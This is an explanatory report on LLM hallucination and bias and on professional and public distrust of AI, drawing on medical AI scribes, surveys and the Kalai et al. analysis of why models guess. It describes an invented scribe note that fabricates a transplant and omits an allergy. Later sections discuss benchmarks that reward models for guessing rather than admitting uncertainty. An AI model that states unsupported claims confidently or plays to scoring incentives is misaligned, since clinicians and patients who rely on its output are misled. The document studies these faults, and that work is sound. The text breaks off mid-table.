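# Hallucination and bias in AI outputs as grounds for distrust among professionals and the public

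## What hallucination, bias and trust mean

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, presents as fact. A model is biased when its outputs or errors differ systematically between groups of people in ways that the groups' needs or circumstances do not justify. Clinicians, lawyers, journalists and members of the public often cite hallucination or bias as a reason not to trust AI. Each term covers several faults, and a reader has a fair chance of noticing some but almost no chance of noticing others. This matters most in high-stakes settings, where an undetected error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or rights. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and much of it concerns AI scribes, programs that record and transcribe a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects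 and signs.

### A consultation and its note

Suppose that a woman of 58 sees her family doctor, with her husband beside her. For three weeks she has felt a tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs, and it passes when she rests. She mentions that penicillin once brought her out in hives. Her husband had a kidney transplant last year; she has been looking after him and is tired. The doctor says that this is possibly angina, a symptom of poor blood supply to the heart, orders an electrocardiogram and refers her to a heart clinic. The scribe produces this draft:

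> A 58-year-old woman who had a kidney transplant last year has had three weeks of chest tightness when climbing stairs, relieved by rest. The assessment is that the tightness is due to anxiety. The plan is to do an electrocardiogram, as a normal resting trace will rule out angina, and to refer her to a heart clinic.

The claim about the electrocardiogram is a factuality error, a statement that conflicts with facts about the world. People with angina can have a normal trace at rest. A doctor who was not in the room could catch the error from general knowledge.

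The transplant is a faithfulness error because the source given to the model, in this case the transcript, does not support it. Her husband had the operation. A reader could not detect the mistake from the note alone, since women of 58 do have kidney transplants, and a locum who read the note next month might well choose her drugs as if she had had one. The missing hives are an omission, which means the output leaves out something important in the source or the case. A careful reader may notice that the note has no line for allergies and ask her about them, but could not learn from the note what she had already told the doctor.

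"Due to anxiety" is harder to classify. It is unfaithful to the transcript because the doctor did not say it, and it may also be a biased inference. A cardiologist would find the diagnosis odd for symptoms that come with effort and go with rest, but could not tell whether it came from the doctor or the software. A single note cannot establish bias either. Someone would have to run the same conversation many times, changing only the patient's sex, and find that "anxiety" appears more often in the women's notes.

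The case is invented, but clinicians have encountered very similar errors. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used a commercial scribe at the University of California, Irvine. The clinicians described drafts that put a spouse's transplant in the patient's history, stated a possible diagnosis as definite, or left out negative answers to screening questions. Most were heavy users who had agreed to an interview, so their accounts show what kinds of error occur, but not how common each is.

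Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), all employees of the scribe company Tortus AI, sorted such errors more finely in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They divided hallucinations into fabrications, negations (the note denies a clinically relevant fact), unsupported causes, and mixtures of unrelated topics. They called an error major if, uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. All four errors in the invented note would probably meet that test. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then checked the transcript for anything the note had left out. A colleague who opens the record months later will usually have only the note. Asgari and colleagues worried most about negations because a reader who finds two contradictory statements and can't check the conversation may not know which is true.

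### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term. In early work on images, it described a program's ability to fill in a sharp face from a low-resolution picture, according to Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace its later use in work on language. Machine translation researchers used it for output unrelated to the translation they had asked for. Researchers working on summarization extended it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The term now also covers factual errors.

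A sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies general question answering would not, because it is true. These two standards are usually called faithfulness and factuality, though *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several overlapping schemes and no agreed framework.

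Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state their standard openly by specifying a reference world *W*, which might be a transcript or a database, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function then labels each claim in the output "true", "false" or "unknown", and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is labelled false.

The scheme classes the transplant claim as false only if the transcript counts as a complete account of the patient's history. If the transcript is just a record of what people said that morning, the claim is unknown, because nobody said that she had *not* had a transplant, and so it does not count as a hallucination. That is too lenient for a medical record, where listing an operation without evidence is dangerous whether or not anyone can refute it. Clinical studies tend to be stricter. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic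 Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of AI-written discharge instructions, counts as a hallucination any added clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails.

Other medical definitions are much broader. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) has seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. *Beyond human ears* (2025), a commentary on scribes, points out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies. A hallucination rate of two per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the assessors counted. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) report in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" altogether, arguing that a model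 is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

The meaning of "bias" also varies. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), an evaluation of an outpatient trial, 16% of surveyed staff reported bias in a scribe's drafts. The evaluation describes a tendency towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. This tendency is a fault in any tool, but it is bias between groups only if it distorts some people's notes more than others'.

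### Text generators and scan readers

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. Its developers set those probabilities by training it on a very large body of writing. To draft a note, the scribe gives the model the transcript and an instruction. The model selects a probable first fragment, adds it to the text, recomputes the probabilities and selects again until the note is complete. The transcript makes matching words more probable but does not rule out others, so the note can still record a transplant under the wrong name.

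A classifier that reads scans has a far narrower range of outputs. It takes an image and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, sometimes with a mark on the suspect area. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one such tool, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 2026, that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A tool like this can miss a tumour or flag a harmless shadow, and it can make either error more often in women than in men. It cannot report a past operation that never happened, because its output doesn't include the patient's history.

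The narrow output also affects how people respond to it. A box on an X-ray prompts the radiologist to look at the spot. But Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that fluent prose resembles testimony. Readers use it in their own reasoning as they would a colleague's account, and they may treat its confident manner as a sign that it is correct.

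Some products now do both jobs. In June 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to a tool that analyses chest X-rays and drafts the report, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but is not permission to sell. Such a tool can misread the image, and it can also write a sentence that the image does not support. Two months later the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comment on how to assess their risks and monitor them once they are in use.

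### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust in a machine as the expectation that it will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. People rely on a machine when they act on its output, whether or not they trust it.

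Trust influences how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system and have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people sometimes have to use a system they do not much trust. A doctor at the end of a crowded clinic may sign every draft from an AI scribe despite having a low opinion of it, and a survey of trust would miss the danger. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who look for health information, cites experimental evidence that task complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

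Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match what the machine can do, which they called "calibrated" trust. In work on language models, calibration usually means the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so "warranted trust" is a clearer name. It means being as willing to rely on a tool as its tested reliability at the task justifies. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

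Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Researchers who study AI advice now use "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance has several sources, including automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or a check would have shown it was wrong.

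A good average result can hide over-reliance. If 95 of an AI scribe's 100 notes are sound and the doctor signs all of them unread, she has over-relied on the tool five times. Raees and Papangelis reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By that standard she has shown no skill, because the 95 sound notes are due to the tool's accuracy.

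The trust that a single tool warrants also varies. Lee and See argued that trust should match the function in use and the current conditions. Clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed reported that drafts could mix up speakers when relatives, staff or interpreters were present. A doctor who checks the history more closely after those visits has better-founded trust than one who spends thirty seconds on every note.

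### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A classifier's tested reliability is calculated from a few counts. Suppose a tool analyses 1,000 chest X-rays, and 20 of the patients have a lung tumour.

| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here only 18 of 116, or about 16%. A radiologist who follows up every flag will get more than five false alarms for each tumour found.

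The low figure comes from the rarity of tumours. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. If the same tool reads 1,000 scans at a specialist clinic where 200 patients have tumours, it flags 180 of them along with 80 healthy people, and the predictive value rises to 69%. Neither sensitivity nor specificity has changed. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on this arithmetic: designers often set an alarm without regard to how rare the danger is, and people who hear too many false alarms stop using the system.

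The same counts can reveal bias. If ten of the 20 tumours were in women and both missed tumours were among those ten, sensitivity would be 80% for women and 100% for men. However, two missed tumours are far too few to rule out chance.

A scribe's note is harder to fit into the table, because there is no fixed list of things it might have got wrong. A program that checks notes does fit. If 20 of every 1,000 sentences in the drafts were unsupported, and a checker had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 98 of its 116 flags would fall on supported sentences, and doctors might soon learn to dismiss the flags.

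Even good counts describe a tool's record over many cases, but the doctor has to judge a single draft. Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy alone does not justify relying on a particular output. They say the system must also signal the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest the basis of its output, and respect the knowledge of users and of the people affected. They offer these as principles and have no validated way to score them. The second principle would help in the invented case, because a link from "kidney transplant" to the words in the transcript would let the doctor see in seconds whose transplant it was.

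Evidence of this sort is too specific to settle whether to trust AI in general. A doctor can learn little about how an AI scribe will perform in a visit with an interpreter from its results with patients who come alone, and an AI scan reader's predictive value at a specialist clinic does not carry over to mass screening. The narrower question that a hospital, a law firm or a patient can hope to answer is what evidence should make people rely more or less on a given tool's output for a given task and population.

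## What professionals and the public object to

### Doctors

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covers 1,692 US doctors surveyed between 15 January and 2 February 2026. According to its summary, over 80% use AI at work, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Given a list of 17 uses, 72% said they currently incorporated at least one into their practice, compared with 48% in 2024, when the list had 15. Doctors used AI mostly to handle text, with 39% using it to summarise research and standards of care and 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it for help with diagnosis.

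Of the doctors, 76% said that AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, yet 40% were equally excited and concerned about it. Their chief concerns were patient privacy and the patient-doctor relationship. When the association asked what would help them adopt AI, 88% called validation of safety and efficacy important, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Wanting validation before using a tool doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor thinks current tools are unsafe. The association also reports that 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills.

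*Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 1,006 UK general practitioners (GPs) about ChatGPT and the rival chatbots that Google and Microsoft then offered. About 55% of the GPs expected such tools to increase inequities in care, and 54% expected a greater risk of harm to patients. Some of the same doctors also expected benefits, since 59% agreed that AI would improve documentation.

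Only a fifth of these GPs had used generative AI in clinical work, so most were making predictions about models that are now nearly three years old. The researchers recruited through a website for doctors. Of the doctors they emailed, 19% completed the survey, compared with 4% of those who could see only a notice on the home page. The GPs who replied differed from UK GPs as a whole in age, sex and region.

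Kharko and colleagues also asked how the tools would affect a doctor's risk of legal action. About a third (34%) expected the risk to rise and 44% did not know. (The paper's text gives 20% for a rise, but the counts in its table, 64 users of AI and 276 non-users, add up to 34% of the sample.) GPs who had used AI were far less likely to answer "don't know" than those who had not, 27% against 48%, but almost as likely to expect more legal risk, 31% against 34%. Users were more optimistic than non-users on the other questions. Experience may have reassured them, or less worried doctors may have been more willing to try the tools, but a survey taken at a single date cannot show which.

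*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026), a review of 35 studies published from 2020 onwards, found that privacy was the most prominent worry among mental health clinicians. Clinicians also feared inaccurate or insensitive responses, over-reliance by colleagues and clients, and confusion about who would be responsible for any harm. They disagreed about bias. The review cites four studies in which clinicians raised it as a concern, for instance because unrepresentative training data might produce worse outputs for minorities, and three in which some clinicians hoped that AI would make clinical decisions less biased. Hudson and colleagues did not appraise the studies' quality, so their review is a better guide to the range of concerns than to how common each one is.

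Firms that sell to the health sector have also surveyed clinicians. In a survey by athenahealth, which makes medical-record software, doctors' most commonly cited concerns were the loss of human interaction (61%), over-reliance on AI for diagnosis (58%) and improper diagnosis (53%), according to United States of Care (2025). *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, from Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to clinicians, reports that 74% of clinicians expect "deskilling" to be one of the greatest risks of over-reliance. The advisory firm Rock Health and the American Academy of Family Physicians surveyed over 1,200 primary care clinicians in late 2024, according to TechTarget's *PCPs seek additional training to fully trust healthcare AI*. Nearly 70% of the family physicians wanted medico-legal protection before they would trust AI tools, according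 to Rock Health's *AI Is in the Doctor’s Bag*. All three firms sell products or advice on this subject, which is a reason to give their percentages less weight, but the worries they list are much the same as those in the independent studies.

### The public

In October 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,111 US adults where they get health information and how accurate they find it. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of those who get it from health care providers called it extremely or very accurate. For AI chatbots the share was 18%, according to the digital health site DHInsights. Most chatbot users chose the middle answer, "somewhat accurate". For social media the share was 7%.

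Pew asked people about a source's accuracy only if they used that source at least rarely. The 18% figure excludes the 59% who never consult chatbots about health, so the low rating came from people with some experience of the tools.

Many users nevertheless find chatbots helpful. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of another 3,488 adults, 34% of whom had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing their symptoms. Among the chatbot health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% of little or no help. The 34% includes anyone who ever used a chatbot for these reasons, so it does not show a jump from the October survey, in which 22% got health information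 from chatbots at least sometimes and about 40% ever did.

Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever did, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

But readers can report only the inaccuracies they notice or think they notice. Some of the 57% may have disbelieved a true statement, and some of the other respondents may have believed a false one. Errors that readers cannot detect, like the husband's transplant in the invented clinical note, cannot appear in a survey of users, however serious they are.

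### How the question changes the answer

Polls on whether Americans would accept AI in their own care give very different results. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) covers Gallup's survey. The news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care* (2026) covers a survey that Pew published in October, and *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) explains that the answers came from Pew's June panel. *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (Lindell, 2026) describes a poll by Ohio State University's medical centre, and *Most Americans trust AI-generated health information, study says* (Medical Economics) describes one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figure.

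| Poll | What people judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidya, on Gallup | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, if a clinician can review and override them | Over half comfortable |
| Lindell, on Ohio State | AI as part of their health care | 42% open to it |
| *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care*, on Pew | Their provider relying on AI for their diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable |
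| Medical Economics, on Annenberg | AI in clinical decisions | 36% comfortable |
| Handler and colleagues | Their doctor using AI | About 25% comfortable |

The same person could consistently report being comfortable in Gallup's poll and uncomfortable in Pew's. Gallup's question specified that a clinician could overrule the AI, while Pew's described a provider who "relied on" it, which may suggest a doctor who defers to the output. The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording may not explain the whole difference in results. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to put each question to a random half of the same sample.

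Gallup also surveyed clinicians. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of those in primary care believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 points below the share of patients who said they were. The 36% reflects what clinicians believed about their patients, not their own comfort. Yesil attaches the promise of human oversight to the public's answer but not to the clinicians', so part of the gap may come from the wording. The same survey found that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year and 20% had received formal training in it. The lack of training is a more practical worry, because the patients' comfort depended on a clinician who could catch the machine's mistakes.

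Many patients also want to know when a provider is using AI. Among US adults, 72% say it is extremely or very important that a provider tells them (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). At least eight in ten want to be told when AI analyses their scans, diagnoses a condition or explains lab results, according to the Pew Research Center. Yet 53% feel they have little or no control over how AI is used in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

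### Why use and distrust can rise together

In Ohio State's polls, the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and the share who thought AI could make health care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Yet 51% had used AI to help them make important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. The 2026 poll reached 1,007 people in January and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026). If the 2024 poll was of similar size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point fall.

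Worry about AI seems to discourage people from using it. In Pew's June survey, 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI had used a chatbot for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned. It is unclear why so many people use chatbots when they, or people like them, rate them so poorly.

In the Annenberg poll, 63% found AI summaries in search results at least somewhat reliable, but only 36% were comfortable with AI in clinical decisions. This is partly because people are judging two different activities. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chooses when to use it and can ignore the answer or look elsewhere, whereas a patient may not know that their doctor has consulted one.

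People can also find an answer useful without believing it is highly accurate. Pew's respondents gave speed (28% of all adults), low cost (22%) and embarrassment about the subject (18%) among their reasons for asking chatbots about health. In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, over half of recent AI users said they researched health questions before or after seeing a doctor, according to West Health (2026). A mistake in a list of questions for the doctor will probably do little damage, but a mistake may do a great deal of damage when someone is deciding whether to see a doctor at all. In Pew's survey, 15% of adults had used a chatbot for that decision.

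*One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. In Pew's October survey, people without health insurance were more likely than the insured to turn to chatbots and less likely to call their providers' information highly accurate (47% against 67%). For someone who cannot afford an appointment, the practical alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or nothing, so their reliance on it is weak evidence of its quality. They also have fewer chances to catch its errors.

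Average trust among users can also fall as a tool spreads, even if nobody becomes more suspicious. Suppose 20 people ask a chatbot about their health, and 12 of them trust it strongly. The next year another 20 people, who are more cautious, start using it, and four of them trust it strongly. Use has doubled, but the share of users with strong trust has dropped from 60% to 40%. NORC reports that use grew most among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over, which would be consistent with this effect. However, it cannot explain the decline in Ohio State's poll, which covered adults in general, not just users. Some of those adults may have grown warier after bad experiences with AI or news about it.

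By contrast, more American doctors used AI in 2026 than in 2023, and more thought it helped them care for patients. Familiarity with AI therefore does not always lead to distrust.

### Which objections testing can answer

These percentages measure opinions rather than error rates. Although 54% of GPs expect more harm to patients, the number of harmful mistakes could be high or low. Survey responses might not change even if a company halved its tool's errors, and a scandal in the news could change thousands of responses about tools that work as well as before. Surveys are more useful for deciding what to test and for finding out which objections would remain if the tests went well.

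Hallucinations are the most clearly testable problem, because assessors can check an AI scribe's notes against the transcripts, or an AI diagnosis against one that specialists later confirmed. Researchers can also measure bias by comparing groups of patients, and the mental health clinicians who disagreed about it could each be right about different tools. To test for over-reliance, researchers can plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewing doctors correct. Deskilling takes longer to study, because researchers have to measure how well doctors work unaided before and after a long period of using the tool.

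Even when a test measures an AI tool's error rate precisely, someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. If an AI scribe puts a serious error in one note in 500, for example, the hospital has to decide whether the time saved justifies the errors.

Hudson and colleagues describe clinicians who asked whether the patient, the clinician, the health care organisation or the developer would be responsible for harm. The question would arise less often with a more accurate tool, but courts, legislators and the parties to a contract would still decide who is liable. A GP who fears a lawsuit might reasonably refuse a tool that makes fewer mistakes than she does if she would have to answer for all of its mistakes as well as her own.

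Privacy is only partly a technical matter. Engineers can test whether a system leaks records, but not whether a patient agreed to let a company keep a recording of her consultation. People also differ in what they will accept. Of the chatbot health users in Pew's June survey, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. The loss of human contact, which worried doctors in several of these surveys, is also only partly a technical matter. A trial could measure whether doctors who use a scribe spend more time looking at their patients, but patients would still have to decide how much that matters to them.

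Distrust of companies and institutions is the hardest objection to answer with data. A survey in *JAMA Network Open* found that few Americans trusted health systems to use AI responsibly, according to Healio's *Physician enthusiasm for AI on the rise* (2025). Another of Wolters Kluwer's commercial surveys, *Defining AI's role in the care setting remains a key challenge*, found that 70% of patients were uncomfortable with how drug-company sponsorship might affect clinical decisions. A tester could put the same questions to a sponsored tool and an unsponsored one and count how often each recommends the sponsor's drug. But a result showing no bias would apply only to the version tested, and the company could change the product the following month. Patients who suspect the company's motives would also need some way to hold it accountable later, such as repeated audits, a regulator with access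 to the system, or a contract that the hospital can enforce.

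## Why models state falsehoods and when they admit doubt

When a language model lacks a fact, it can give a wrong answer or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Developers can therefore reduce hallucinations by making models answer correctly more often or abstain more often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

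### Judging statements and writing them

The first stage, pretraining on a huge collection of text, produces a "base model" whose output statistically resembles that text. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The paper's mathematical result concerns base models.

Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. In their hypothetical test, half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can serve as the sorter because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If there are *E* plausible errors, the sorter accepts any statement with a probability above 1/*E* and rejects the rest.

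A model that sorts badly must also write badly. If the sorter accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/*E*, so it will sometimes write it. If the sorter rejects valid statements, the argument takes one more step. A model that matches its training text gives the rejected statements, taken together, about the same probability as the text does. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/*E*, so when errors vastly outnumber valid statements, most of that probability has to fall on errors. Adding the two cases together gives

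error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The factor of two appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test. The last term, δ (delta), measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the share of the text that the sorter accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

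Suppose the model is asked for someone's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. If the sorter gets 10% of birthday statements wrong and δ is 1%, at least 18.5% of the model's responses will be errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. A model can learn a spelling rule from some words and apply it to others, but it can't work out a stranger's date of birth from their name. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will face a fact it has never seen. The share of a sample made up of things that appear only once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs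 to a new species is about 20%.

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many documents repeat it, but an ordinary person's might appear only in an obituary.

The exact bound holds with at least 99% probability and subtracts three terms from the 20%: 2/364, δ, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. Before subtracting δ, the bound is 18% with 100 million examples, where the last term is about 1.5 percentage points, and 8% with one million, where it is about 12 points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the share of facts seen once, so the bound is close to the best possible for large training sets.

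A base model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but that answer is rare in its training text. Obituaries, for example, state dates, so a model that imitates them will too, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. If the model abstained much more often than would be typical of the text, δ would be large and the formula would no longer imply that the model must make errors.

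### What the proof leaves open

The bound therefore applies to a base model of any design, as long as δ stays small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can increase δ.

The proof therefore does not show that every AI system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never does, because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is reliable but not very useful. A chatbot could also look up a birthday in a good register, so its answer would not depend on how often the date appeared in training.

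The proof also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, which contains errors and many phrasings of the same fact, to produce more hallucinations than the bound requires. A more serious simplification for medicine is that all errors count equally, so a wrong middle initial in a patient's record counts as much as a wrong allergy.

The birthday argument also doesn't explain the invented clinical note that recorded a husband's kidney transplant as his wife's. The model had the correct fact, because the transcript said whose operation it was. Kalai and colleagues attribute some such errors to models that are poorly suited to the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered two or three. Language models process text in fragments such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. A related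 model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. Likewise, a scribe that confuses two speakers may need a better way to track who is talking, and more medical knowledge might not help.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but developers compare their models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. Only the tenth gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it could still score "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contained a hallucination.

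OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two points higher despite making almost three times as many errors. If the scoring deducted just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, the newer model would score higher.

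Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a penalty in the instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, at 0.75 it costs three, and at 0.9 it costs nine. (The paper prints the cost at 0.75 as two, but its own formula gives three.) With a cost of three, a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. If it is 60% sure, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

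Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the task and the user. A hospital testing a tool for one task can match the penalty to the harm much more closely. If its doctors judge that one wrong drug dose does as much harm as nine right ones do good, they can set the penalty at nine times the credit for a right answer and look for a tool that abstains unless its confidence is above 90%.

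The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that hallucinations persist because of grading is an argument about incentives. The paper reports no experiment in which changing benchmark scoring made models hallucinate less. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training, whatever public leaderboards reward.

### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

Researchers have tried to train models to abstain. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, such as unanswerable questions paired with "I don't know". Another is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Developers can include a penalty for wrong answers in that score. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that such work changes how models behave without explaining how they decide to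 answer.

Their own study tested ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The questions either had no definite answer, asked about a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which had been removed. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared the scores of its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention, such as "Unsure". The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

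The gap between the two scores helped predict whether a question was answerable. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, a model leaned further towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the models and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted the pressure, about 5% of the total in the median model. Components that favoured answering tended to act early in processing, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse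 the decision. Amplifying these later components barely reduced the unsupported answers. But a small separate program that read the signals from all the components that mattered chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default, and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

These results suggest that a model can hallucinate even when it contains a usable signal that it should abstain. Nguyen and colleagues found similar gains in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, but it isn't clear that the largest commercial models work the same way. The study's test questions also had no available answer, whereas a doctor's question often has an answer that the model has learned wrongly. A hospital could add such a program to a commercial model only if the company gave the hospital access to the model's inner workings.

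### Calibration

A rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure" works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The table shows two imaginary tools that each answer 300 questions and attach a confidence to every answer.

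| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, tool A | Right, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |

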